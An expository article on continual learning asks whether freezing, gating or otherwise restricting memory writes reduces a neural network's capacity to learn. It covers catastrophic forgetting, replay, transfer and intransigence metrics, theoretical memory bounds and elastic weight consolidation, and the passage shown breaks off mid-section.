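# Does restricting what a learning system may write to memory reduce its capacity to learn?

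## What a memory write is, and how the cost of restricting it is measured

A learning system is a program whose past inputs change its later behaviour. A *memory write* is any lasting change, in the system or in something attached to it, that makes this possible. The change only has to outlast the input that caused it, so some writes last for years and others only until the end of a document. Engineers often restrict writing, usually because a system that writes freely can damage what it already knows. Neural-network researchers have long asked whether these restrictions also make the system worse at learning. The question is easy to answer badly, because a system can forget almost nothing simply by learning very little.

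### Stores and restrictions

Neural networks store most of what they learn in their *weights*, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps and spreads each piece of knowledge across many of them. *Fast weights* are a much smaller internal memory that changes while the model reads, the way a person reading a novel keeps track of who is in the room. *External memory* is text or records outside the model, which the model can read and sometimes edit.

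Researchers used to use the term continual learning, which means learning from a stream of changing tasks or data, only for changes to a model's weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats weight updates as only the classical case. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents (programs in which a language model takes actions and sees the results), defines an agent's learning as updates to its weights, to persistent state outside them, or to both. It isn't always clear which store holds a given improvement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and similar systems, suggests testing this by clearing the context, deleting the records or restoring the old weights, and seeing whether the improvement disappears.

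*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning after release into three levels. At the in-context level, a system accumulates information during a session, as when a chatbot refers back to an earlier question, and loses it when the session ends. At the storage-based level, it writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. At the parameter-based level, experience after release changes the weights. A system that learns at none of these levels is frozen, and its responses to a given input follow the same distribution for every user on every day.

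These levels don't match the stores exactly. Pacchiardi and colleagues place test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights as inputs arrive, at the parameter-based level. But one such method, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares with seven others, resets its weights between inputs, so nothing carries over. So it helps to ask separately which store changes and how long the change lasts.

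Four kinds of restriction apply to these stores.

- *Freezing* means that a store never changes after a given point, though the system still reads it. A printed encyclopaedia is frozen. So are the weights of most language models once their makers release them.
- *Gating* means that a rule or a learned number decides whether, or how strongly, something gets written. A voice-activated recorder has a gate: it runs only when the sound is loud enough.
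- *Selective writing* limits what goes in, or which part of the store may change, like the rule that a student may bring one sheet of notes to an exam. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) has a prompt of this sort for agents. After each successful run the model may extract at most three lessons, which must not overlap or contain names and values specific to the task.
- *Outside control* gives the decision to a person or to another program, as when a bank clerk cannot alter an account until a supervisor approves.

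These categories overlap. A gate that lets through one item in a hundred is a form of selective writing, and Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend both gated adaptation and "circuit-breakers" that pause learning or roll it back. Their concern is that a system that keeps learning after release can drift away from the behaviour its developers tested, which has little to do with forgetting.

### Why free writing destroys old knowledge

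The older reason for restriction is the *stability-plasticity dilemma*. Plasticity is how well a system can learn something new, and stability is how well it keeps what it knows while doing so. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, used the phrase as a section heading. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, described the dilemma for a network that sorts patterns into categories it creates itself. Such a network must change in response to significant new events but not to irrelevant or endlessly repeated ones. They argued that a single subsystem working alone is either too rigid to form new categories or so unstable that it never stops recoding the old ones.

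To address this, they added a second subsystem that responds to novelty. When an input matches no existing category well enough, this subsystem resets the network's current choice and starts a search for a better category, or for an unused part of the network in which to build one. A single parameter called vigilance sets how much mismatch the network tolerates. In present terms this mechanism is a gate, and it was meant to make new learning possible as much as to protect old learning.

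*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a standard network, without such protection, on simple sums. The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) perfectly. They then trained it on the corresponding "twos". Within one to five learning trials, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs after a first also forget some of the first, but gradually. A large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data, as in this network, is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

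French traces the collapse to the networks' use of one set of weights for every input. Sharing weights makes these networks useful because it lets them generalise from one case to another, but it also means that a change made for one input alters the response to others. A toy network with two weights and the output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows the effect. Task A is to output 1 on the input (1, 0), which the network does with the weights (1, 0). Task B is to output 0 on the input (1, 1), where the network currently outputs 1. Gradient descent, the usual training rule, shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Both components of B's input equal 1, so it lowers both weights by the same amount and stops at (0.5, −0.5). The network now gets B right, but its output on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

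This loss was avoidable, since the weights (1, −1) solve both tasks. If an engineer freezes $w_1$ before training on B, gradient descent finds that solution, and the network learns B without losing A. If the engineer freezes $w_2$ instead, the network can learn B only by taking $w_1$ to zero, which erases A entirely. If the engineer freezes both weights, the network retains A but never learns B. A restriction can therefore leave the network able to learn B fully or not at all, depending on which weights it covers.

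The same reasoning carries over to large networks, at least for small steps. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of the error on A and on B, and $\eta$ for the step size. One training step on B changes the error on A by roughly

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \, (g_A \cdot g_B).$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and the error on A rises. If they are at right angles, A is unaffected, and if they point in similar directions, training on B improves A. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, built a method on this check. It keeps some examples from each old task, computes the products before every update and, if any is negative, replaces the update with the nearest one that, to first order, does not raise the error on old tasks. Interference therefore depends on how tasks relate, and a restriction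 that blocks harmful overlap may also block helpful overlap. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, say that methods that freeze the original weights and give each task its own parameters isolate tasks well but weaken transfer between them.

Early attempts to reduce overlap had a similar drawback. French's own method sharpened the network's internal activity so that only a few units responded strongly to each pattern, which confined most of the change to fewer weights. Forgetting fell significantly, as long as there weren't too many patterns. But according to his review, this kind of sparse coding made networks generalise less well to new examples. The review also describes work in which interference vanished without any restriction. The researchers had first trained the network on random samples from the same highly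 regular domain, so new examples looked much like old ones and learning them disrupted little of what the network already knew.

Unrestricted training can cause forgetting, and over a long run it can also reduce a network's ability to learn new tasks. This separate problem is called *loss of plasticity*.

### Replay, and the pairing of fast and slow stores

*Replay* is a remedy for forgetting that leaves every weight free to change. It mixes old examples into the new training data, so each update depends on both. Researchers tried many ways of choosing the old examples, and according to French, all of them made forgetting less severe. Anthony Robins showed in 1995 that the original examples aren't necessary. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs, called "pseudopatterns", with the new material. Pseudopatterns approximate what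 the network had learned and protect it, though less well than the real examples would.

Replay has different drawbacks. Chen and colleagues note that it takes storage and that keeping raw data raises privacy problems. Each old example also takes up training time. Replay is still a hard baseline to beat. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, describes how a very simple method based on a buffer of stored examples outperformed many sophisticated methods on standard benchmarks. Anyone who restricts memory writes to protect old knowledge should show what the restriction adds beyond replay, or why replay can't be used.

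*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995), a well-known account of the brain, also includes replay. It starts from the fact that damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories and spares remote ones. It proposes that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and then reinstates them in the neocortex, whose connections change a little each time, and that remote memory is the sum of those changes. Because each change is small, the neocortex can extract the structure that many experiences share without any one experience overwriting the rest.

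Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut had tried something similar inside a single network in 1987. They gave each connection a fast weight, which changed and decayed quickly, and a slow weight, which did neither. French doubted that this could protect old knowledge against more than one or two new patterns. He had more hope for designs with two separate networks, one for new material and one for long-term storage, which pass pseudopatterns back and forth. He built one such design, Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset independently built another, and both forgot gradually. The slow store in such a system accepts little at a time, but the system can still learn quickly because writes to the fast store are not restricted. How much restricting one store reduces learning therefore depends on what the other stores can still take in.

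### Measuring what a restriction costs

The usual bookkeeping is a matrix of test scores. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato train a model on $T$ tasks in order and, after each task, test it on all of them. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ once the model has finished training on task $i$. The diagonal entries $R_{i,i}$ are the scores on each task just after learning it, and the last row holds the final scores. They define three summaries:

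$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

ACC is the final average accuracy. BWT, *backward transfer*, is the change in accuracy on earlier tasks after the model has learned later ones, and a negative value means forgetting. FWT, *forward transfer*, is the change in accuracy on a task due to earlier learning, measured before the model trains on that task. The baseline $b_i$ is the accuracy of the randomly initialized network. A random baseline makes little sense for a language model that is already trained, so *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* subtracts the original model's score instead.

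Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, pointed out that backward transfer can understate forgetting. Suppose accuracy on the first of four tasks runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as training proceeds. Backward transfer compares the last figure with the first and gives a loss of 0.2. Measuring from the peak gives a loss of 0.3 and keeps the early gain from 0.7 to 0.8 visible. Both measures are based only on the network's answers, and a network can score zero on a task without having lost what it learned. French's review describes networks that seemed to have lost everything and then relearned it very quickly.

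Chaudhry and colleagues also gave a name to the opposite failure. *Intransigence* is the inability to learn a new task, and they define it for task $k$ as

$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k},$$

where $a_{k,k}$ is the learner's accuracy on the task just after training on it and $a_k^*$ is the accuracy of a reference model. Their reference trains on the data of all tasks so far at once, so the gap mixes the effect of the restriction with the ordinary difficulty of learning in sequence. To isolate the restriction, the better reference is an unrestricted learner that goes through the same tasks in the same order. *Intransigence* below means the gap to that learner unless a source uses the original definition.

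An invented example shows why the separate figures are necessary. Two copies of a model each score 70 on task A after learning it. One then learns task B without a restriction on memory writes, and the other learns it with one.

| Learner | A after learning A | A after learning B | B after learning B | Backward transfer | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 70 | 40 | 75 | −30 | 57.5 |
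| Restricted | 70 | 65 | 50 | −5 | 57.5 |

The two learners have the same average, but one has lost 30 points of old ability, while the other has lost 5 and has an intransigence of 25 on the new task. Forward transfer does not distinguish them either, because it depends on scores on B from before the learners diverge. Which learner is better depends on how much A matters relative to B, and they tie only because the average weights both tasks equally.

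For cases like this Lopez-Paz and Ranzato offer a rule: when two models have similar average accuracy, prefer the one with larger backward and forward transfer. As a guide to learning ability the backward half of this rule is risky. The definitions imply that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{i,i} = \text{ACC} - \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}.$$

The left side is the average score on each task right after learning it. If two models have the same final accuracy, the one with better backward transfer must have learned its tasks less well initially. In the table, those averages are 72.5 for the unrestricted learner and 60 for the restricted one. A reader who wants a stable model may accept weaker initial learning in return for less forgetting.

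Most methods have a setting that trades new learning against retained ability, such as the strength of a penalty, the learning rate or the number of training steps. Chaudhry and colleagues describe how a heavily restrained model forgets less but learns the new task less well, which they call intransigence, while a weakly restrained one learns the new task but forgets the old ones. Running a method at many settings gives many pairs of scores, one for new learning and one for retained ability. The pairs that no other setting beats on both scores form the method's *learning-forgetting frontier*. A restriction is worth having if it moves this frontier outward. If it only moves the learner to a different point on the same frontier, a shorter training run might have done as well.

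A fair test therefore compares both forgetting at equal new learning and new learning at equal forgetting. In the example, a researcher could stop the unrestricted learner when it reaches 50 on B. If its score on A is then 55, the restriction has preserved ten points on A without reducing learning on B. If its score on A is still 66, the restriction has achieved nothing that stopping early would not. The researcher would also loosen the restriction until the restricted learner's score on A falls to 40, and check whether its score on B exceeds 75. Sometimes no setting brings the restricted learner up to the unrestricted one's score on the new task, which is probably the clearest evidence that a restriction has reduced the capacity to learn.

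Backward transfer alone can make a network that learned more look like a worse learner. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. When an ordinary network saw each task's data once, backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes over each task, it was −0.40. By the identity above, average accuracy just after learning each task also rose from about 0.61 to about 0.81, so the network forgot more partly because it had learned more.

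Their own method, which checks for harmful updates, reached a final average accuracy of 0.86 after one pass, with backward transfer of +0.05. That implies an accuracy of about 0.81 just after each task, against 0.61 for the ordinary network, so here the restricted learner did better on new tasks as well as old. This may be partly because rotated digits are closely related, and a network that retains what it learned at one angle has a head start on the next. The comparison was also uneven, because the restricted learner had a store of old examples that the ordinary network lacked, and its training took 135 seconds of processor time against 11. On a harder set of colour photographs, the method's final accuracy rose from 0.487 to 0.654 as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato enlarged the store from 200 examples to 5,120.

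A fair comparison therefore needs equal budgets. *Physical AI* calls for matched task sequences and matched storage, citing results from LIBERO, a set of robot-learning tasks, where plain sequential training could beat purpose-built lifelong-learning methods on forward transfer while retaining less. The scoring rules must match too. Chaudhry and colleagues show that a test becomes much easier when the model is told which task an image belongs to. After five tasks of two digits each, the model then has to choose between two answers instead of ten.

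For agents with external notes, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends running the agent once with its memory intact and once with the memory reset, with the same model, tools, context and computing budget. It also recommends testing the same ability before the agent acquires it, immediately afterwards, and again after a controlled update. A single score at the end of a long history cannot show when a benefit appeared, or whether it vanished and came back.

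## What theory says about learners with limited memory

A store with $b$ writable bits can be in at most $2^b$ different states, so it can hold at most $b$ bits of what a learner learns after a restriction begins. Suppose the learner has to memorise the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, each chosen by a coin toss, which takes twenty bits. If the store has 32 bits and an engineer freezes 12 of them, the remaining 20 can hold all the answers. If the engineer freezes 20, only 12 remain, and at least eight bits of information about the answers will stay unknown however the learner trains.

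So a restriction must reduce learning once the new material needs more bits than the restriction leaves free. It may also reduce learning before that point, but doesn't have to. In the toy network with two weights, freezing $w_2$ left the other weight free to change, but that was the wrong weight. The number of bits needed also depends on the material. If all twenty answers are the same, one bit is enough, and if the frozen part of the store already contains a rule that predicts the answers, the learner has to write very little.

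Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this limit for a learner that predicts a stream of labels. The learner compresses everything it has seen into a state $U_t$ (its weights, plus any examples it keeps) and uses that state to predict the next label, $Y_{t+1}$. The measure of error is based on log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens, and compares the learner with an ideal predictor that remembers everything. If the learner makes the best predictions its state allows, then

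$$\text{error with no data} - \text{error with } U_t = I(Y_{t+1}; U_t) \le H(U_t).$$

The middle term is the information the state carries about the next label. $H(U_t)$ is the total information in the state, roughly the number of bits needed to write it down. The improvement can't exceed $H(U_t)$, and it is usually much smaller because most of the information in a state is unrelated to the next label.

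A network with a billion 16-bit weights could in principle hold 16 billion bits, which Kumar and colleagues call its physical capacity. They argue that large networks trained by gradient descent typically use only a fraction of this capacity for what they learn from data, and that much of the rest makes training easier. One of their examples is distillation, in which engineers train a small network to copy a large network's outputs. The small network usually performs much better than it would after training on the original labels, so it evidently had the capacity for knowledge that training on those labels would not have produced. Freezing much of a large network may therefore leave enough capacity for what it has to learn, but still slow its learning because the frozen weights can no longer help with training.

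A learner with a fixed amount of computation can use only a limited amount of external memory. Adding disk space does not remove this limit, because a larger store takes more computation to search.

### How much memory it takes to forget nothing

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what a learner would have to store to never forget. For each task, they define the set of all weight settings that meet a chosen standard, such as an average error below a given threshold. After every task, an optimal learner must hold a setting that belongs to the sets of all tasks so far. It may carry forward any extra information, but it must succeed on every possible sequence of tasks from a permitted collection.

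The toy network shows why this takes so much memory. Every setting with $w_1 = 1$ solves task A, whatever the value of $w_2$. A learner that finishes A at (1, 0) and stores only those two numbers has no record that $w_2$ can change without affecting task A. Task B requires (1, −1), but a different second task might have required (1, 3). To be ready for any such task, the learner has to remember the whole line of solutions to A.

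Knoblauch and colleagues define *perfect memory* as the ability to reconstruct at least one member of every group of equally good settings that past tasks have not ruled out. This doesn't require keeping every training example. Their proof assumes, along with some technical conditions, that the permitted collection is rich enough that, for each of these groups, some sequence of tasks singles it out. A learner that had lost track of a remaining group might then meet tasks that leave that group as the only solution.

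They also argue that optimal continual learning is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The learner must find a point that several solution sets share. This is at least as hard as deciding whether such a point exists, which is very hard for some kinds of set. Their example is less convincing, because it uses a linear model whose solution sets have flat sides. When a learner has an explicit list of those sides, linear programming finds a common point in polynomial time. The memory result doesn't depend on this example, and it matters more here.

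The theory also gives a reason to expect replay to work better than penalties on changing weights. Replay keeps an approximate copy of the old tasks, from which a learner can work out many of the solutions that still fit them, whereas a penalty relies on a guess about where the old and new solutions overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues cite a large comparison by van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in which replay gave far more reliable results.

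Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, put a number on the memory. Their learner meets $k$ tasks in order. It may draw as many examples as it wants from the current task, but once it moves on, it retains only what it has stored. At the end it must produce one function that has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every task, and it must succeed with a probability of at least 99%. One rule from a known class fits all the tasks perfectly, so the tasks never contradict each other. Write $d$ for the flexibility of that class (its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way) and $s$ for the number of bits in one input. For some classes, any learner that sees the tasks once needs on the order of

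$$\frac{k\,d\,s}{\epsilon}$$

bits of memory. Twice as many tasks take twice as much memory, and there is no discount for having learned similar things before.

A simplified version of their construction shows why the learner needs so much memory. There are $k$ cabinets with $d$ drawers each, and every drawer has a long list of possible codes. Each early task reveals the correct codes for one cabinet. The last task returns to one of the cabinets and shows many wrong codes for its drawers. At test time, the learner must judge whether a code from that cabinet is correct. This is easy if it stored the correct codes, but otherwise it would have to store the long list of wrong ones. Since the learner can't know in advance which cabinet will come back, it has to keep something about every drawer in every cabinet.

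Going through the whole sequence several times can greatly reduce the memory needed. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng give a method for every class of rules that makes $c$ passes and needs about $(k/\epsilon)^{2/c}\,d\,s$ bits, apart from smaller factors. It trains several learners and gives more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong. For 1,000 tasks and a permitted error of 10%, the factor in front of $ds$ is 10,000 with two passes, 100 with four and 10 with eight. With enough passes, a number that grows with the logarithm of $k/\epsilon$, the method needs close to the memory required for a single task.

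The method requires that the learner be allowed to end with a rule from outside the original class. If the final rule must come from that class, then for some classes $c$ passes reduce the memory only to roughly $kds/(c^3\epsilon)$.

The paper connects the extra passes with replay, and mentions robots and self-driving cars, which often return to similar places. A car that drives the same road again gets a second pass without having to store the first, whereas a learner that rereads its own stored examples has already used memory to keep them. The one-pass bound therefore still applies to the learner that uses replay.

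Both papers describe the worst case. Knoblauch and colleagues require success on every permitted sequence of tasks, and Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng built their class of rules to be as demanding as possible. Their results rule out a general method that learns any number of unrelated tasks in a fixed store and forgets nothing. They don't determine how much a large network with spare capacity will lose when someone freezes half of it and trains it on tasks that share most of their structure. These bounds allow that loss to be zero, and only an experiment can show whether it is.

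### The case for forgetting

Kumar and colleagues reject the aim, assumed so far, of keeping everything. They judge a learner by its average reward over an unlimited future, given a limit on computation. By this standard, old knowledge is worth keeping only if it helps later. Their example is a software engineer who forgets a programming language, relearns it quickly when a year-long project needs it, and completes the project.

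Their example of an electricity market illustrates the same point about small memories. Suppose prices alternate forever between two seasonal patterns. A large network can learn both and then stop learning. A small network with room for only one does best by overwriting it each time the season changes, so it has to keep writing to memory even though the two patterns stay the same.

An even smaller case has an exact solution. A learner watches a sequence of zeros and ones, in which each bit differs from the one before with some fixed but unknown probability, and tries to predict the next bit. With ample memory, it can estimate that probability ever more accurately. With one bit of memory, the best it can do is store the latest observation and combine it with its initial guess about how often bits flip. It never learns the true rate, and its excess loss over a learner that knows the rate doesn't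 shrink as more data arrives. The stored bit is useful because the learner rewrites it at every step. If the learner stopped updating it, the stored bit would soon be of little help in predicting the next observation.

Kumar and colleagues turn the stability-plasticity dilemma into a sum. If the inputs don't depend on the past, and the statistics of the whole process stay constant over time, the long-run error from limited memory is

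$$I(\text{future};\, U_{s-1} \mid U_s, O_s) \;+\; I(\text{future};\, O_s \mid U_s),$$

where $O_s$ is the latest observation. The first term is forgetting: information about the future that the previous state contained and that is in neither the new state nor the latest observation. The second is what they call implasticity, meaning useful information in the latest observation that the learner fails to take in. Both terms look forward. Losing a fact that will never matter again adds nothing to either, while the usual tests of old tasks would count it as forgetting.

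One paper calculates the sum of implasticity and forgetting for a learner that tracks a drifting number from noisy readings. At each reading, the learner moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the new value, and it can store that estimate only coarsely. Over most of the range, a larger fraction means less implasticity and more forgetting. The best fraction depends on how noisy the readings are and how fast the number drifts, falling as the drift slows. It is the same for every size of store, so in this model a learner with a small store shouldn't write more cautiously than one with a large store.

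### When retained knowledge gets in the way

Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, express this objective as *average lifelong error*, which they credit to Kumar and colleagues:

$$\text{ALE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\pi_n, o_{n+1})\right].$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the learner at step $n$, $o_{n+1}$ is the next thing it encounters, and $\ell$ measures its error. Unlike final average accuracy, average lifelong error measures how well a learner handles each thing as it encounters it, including while it is still learning. If every error counts the same, the measure gives little weight to an emergency that comes up once in ten years. Lanzillotta and colleagues accept this, and say that retention remains the right standard where memory matters beyond current performance.

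They compare two extreme learners. The *joint-task* learner trains on a mixture of the current task and all earlier ones, each in proportion to its length, as if it had unlimited replay. The *independent-task* learner trains only on the current task and resets its weights whenever a new one begins. Both make the same number of updates and use the same amount of data per update, but the comparison ignores the storage the joint learner needs for old examples. *Transfer Efficiency* is the independent learner's error on a task minus the joint learner's, averaged over the task, so a positive value means keeping information from earlier tasks helped.

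Two quantities account for the difference. *Instability* is how much worse the joint learner is than the independent one after both have settled on the current task. It reflects the compromise between old and new demands. *Transient Error* is the extra error that a learner makes on the way to its settled level, averaged over the whole task. For a task $k$,

$$\text{TE}^k = -\mathcal{I}^k + \left(\delta^k_{\text{independent}} - \delta^k_{\text{joint}}\right),$$

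with $\mathcal{I}$ for Instability and $\delta$ for Transient Error. A learner pays the start-up cost once per task, so its average shrinks as tasks get longer. The bias from old data stays the same at every step. If that bias is positive on average, and the total start-up cost grows more slowly than the length of the task, there is a length beyond which retention does harm. This is the *Critical Task Duration*:

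$$N_{\max} = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{independent}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{joint}}}{\bar{\mathcal{I}}},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the total start-up error on a task, averaged over tasks, and $\bar{\mathcal{I}}$ is the average Instability.

Suppose that starting from scratch produces 10 more units of error in total than starting with retained knowledge, and that retention adds a bias of 0.05 units per step. The formula puts the break-even point at 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 steps. In a task of 100 steps, retention avoids 10 units of error and adds 5, so it lowers the total. In a task of 400 steps, it avoids the same 10 but adds 20, so it raises the total. This assumes that both learners have mostly settled by the break-even point, since otherwise the figure of 10 would still be growing.

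Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the idea on two image-classification benchmarks and one in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. CLEAR has ten classes of photographs whose appearance changes gradually between 2004 and 2014. MD5 is a sequence of five unrelated image datasets. MT10 has ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer. The researchers measured average accuracy for the images and average success rate for the robot throughout training.

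| Benchmark | Steps per task | Independent learner | Joint learner | Transfer Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 3,000 | 0.465 | 0.681 | +0.216 |
| MD5 | 3,000 | 0.470 | 0.430 | −0.040 |
| MT10 | 500 | 0.514 | 0.274 | −0.240 |

Retention helped a great deal when the tasks were similar and hurt when they weren't. The robot result is the largest loss and the noisiest, with a reported spread of more than 0.3 in each learner's success rate. The figures come from a single ordering of the tasks, from easy to hard.

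Longer tasks reduced the benefit of retention on CLEAR, as the formula predicts. At 12,000 steps per task, the joint learner scored 0.732 and the independent learner 0.641, so the gap narrowed from 0.216 to 0.091. The gap never became negative, and the theory doesn't predict that it should, because the measured Instability on CLEAR was close to zero. On MD5 and MT10, retention was already harmful at the shortest duration tested. None of the three benchmarks therefore shows retention changing from helpful to harmful. The best evidence for that change comes from simulations of simpler learners, in which the simulated boundary matched the calculated one.

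These numbers don't measure how much a restriction on memory writes reduces learning. The joint learner can change every weight at any time, but old data in its training mix holds it back. By the tenth of ten equally long tasks, only a tenth of the mix concerns the current one. A frozen or gated learner has no such dilution, but it can't make some changes at all. The independent learner also differs from the usual unrestricted learner, since it discards its weights at every new task. Lanzillotta and colleagues leave a comparison with ordinary continued training to future work.

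The decomposition would still hold for a restricted and an unrestricted learner if both converge. The restricted learner's remaining shortfall on the new task, measured as error, would replace Instability. A restriction that gives a head start could then reduce total error on short tasks but increase it on long ones.

The paper analyses a learner that replays only the last $W$ tasks, which falls between keeping everything and keeping nothing. Assuming simple bowl-shaped error curves, the best window depends on how the best solution moves from task to task. If the solution stays within a fixed region, the best choice in the long run is to keep all the past. If it moves steadily in one direction, the learner should train on the current task alone, because old data biases it towards answers that are no longer correct. If it wanders at random, the best window is in between. In one simulation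 of random wandering, the calculated optimum was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 at ten steps, 2 at a hundred and 1 at a thousand.

The optimum also depends on the learning rate, so a designer can't determine it from the environment alone. In another simulation, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks that could represent exactly the same functions but had their weights scaled in two different ways. Instability was several orders of magnitude higher under one scaling than the other.

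## Elastic weight consolidation: penalising changes to important weights

In the toy network with two weights, freezing $w_1$ saved task A without harming task B, while freezing $w_2$ erased A. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on which weights it covers, and nobody can choose them by inspection in a network with millions of weights. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which estimates how much each weight matters to an old task and then makes the important weights hard to change while the network learns a new one. They took the idea from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged through later learning, and the mouse forgets the skill if researchers selectively erase that growth.

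### How the penalty works

The network first trains on task A in the ordinary way and arrives at the weights $\theta^*_A$. The next step is to estimate each weight's importance. An engineer runs examples of A through the trained network and measures how steeply the log-probability of an answer changes when weight $i$ moves a little. Squaring that slope and averaging over examples gives

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta = \theta^*_A}.$$

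These numbers form the diagonal of the *Fisher information matrix*. Near a minimum, they match the curvature of the error, so they indicate how fast the error on A rises as a weight moves away from its trained value. A weight that A doesn't use has an importance of zero.

The network then trains on B, with a penalty added to B's own error:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2.$$

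The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value. Important weights have stiffer springs, and $\lambda$ sets how much task A counts relative to task B. Any weight can still move if B's error falls by enough to outweigh the penalty. The method stores two extra numbers per weight, its old value and its importance, but no old examples. A third task adds another penalty of the same kind.

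Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. If the data for A and B are independent, then

$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) + \text{constant}.$$

The term $\log p(\theta \mid A)$ describes which weight settings are plausible after A, and it contains everything about A that the network needs while learning B. Storing it exactly is infeasible for a large network, so EWC approximates $p(\theta \mid A)$ with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$. It treats the weights as independent of one another and uses $F_i$ to set how narrow the curve is for each weight. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so the penalty on each weight acts like a spring. If the loss and the importances are both sums over all examples, the derivation sets $\lambda$ to 1. In practice engineers tune $\lambda$, and the original video game experiments used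 400.

### Spare capacity

Take a network with a single weight $\theta$. The error on A is $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, so A's optimum is 0 and $F = 1$. The error on B is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. Adding the penalty and setting the slope to zero gives

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda F}.$$

| $\lambda F$ | Final $\theta$ | Error on B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
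| 9 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.005 |

Any protection for A makes the network worse at B, which is a simple case of intransigence. Here, an engineer could also produce every row of this table without EWC by choosing when to stop training, because unrestricted training on B moves $\theta$ from 0 towards 1 and passes through 0.1 and 0.5 on the way.

We can add a second weight that A does not use and let B need only $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$. Unrestricted training starts at (0, 0), moves both weights equally from the first step and ends at (0.5, 0.5), which raises the error on A to 0.125. EWC penalises changes to $\theta_1$ but not to $\theta_2$, so training ends at (0, 1) for any positive $\lambda$. The network learns B fully and loses nothing on A. Stopping unrestricted training early can't match that, because any progress on B also raises the error on A. In this case the restriction moves the learning-forgetting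 frontier outward.

A very stiff spring on $\theta_1$ does slow learning on B. Only the other weight can move much, so at the same small step size the sum approaches 1 about half as fast. A learner with little training time could therefore do worse on B, even though the restriction doesn't change the score it would eventually reach.

A penalty that treats all weights alike needlessly restricts the spare weight. With equal penalties on both weights and $\lambda = 2$, both stop at 0.25, so the system only half learns B and still gets slightly worse at A.

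Tasks A and B together use up the spare capacity, because A requires $\theta_1 = 0$, B requires the weights to sum to 1, and only (0, 1) satisfies both. If a third task also works at (0, 1), the network can already do it. Otherwise the network must give up some of A or B, or learn the third task incompletely. In these examples, protecting the right weights reduces what the network can finally learn only when no spare capacity remains.

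### Where the importance estimate fails

All of this assumes that the importances are correct. Suppose instead that A depends only on the sum of the two weights, with an error of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2)^2$, and that the weights are at (0, 0). They can then move any distance in opposite directions, by equal amounts, without affecting A. The full Fisher matrix records this in its off-diagonal entries. EWC drops those entries, because a network with a million weights would have a trillion of them, and keeps an importance of 1 for each weight.

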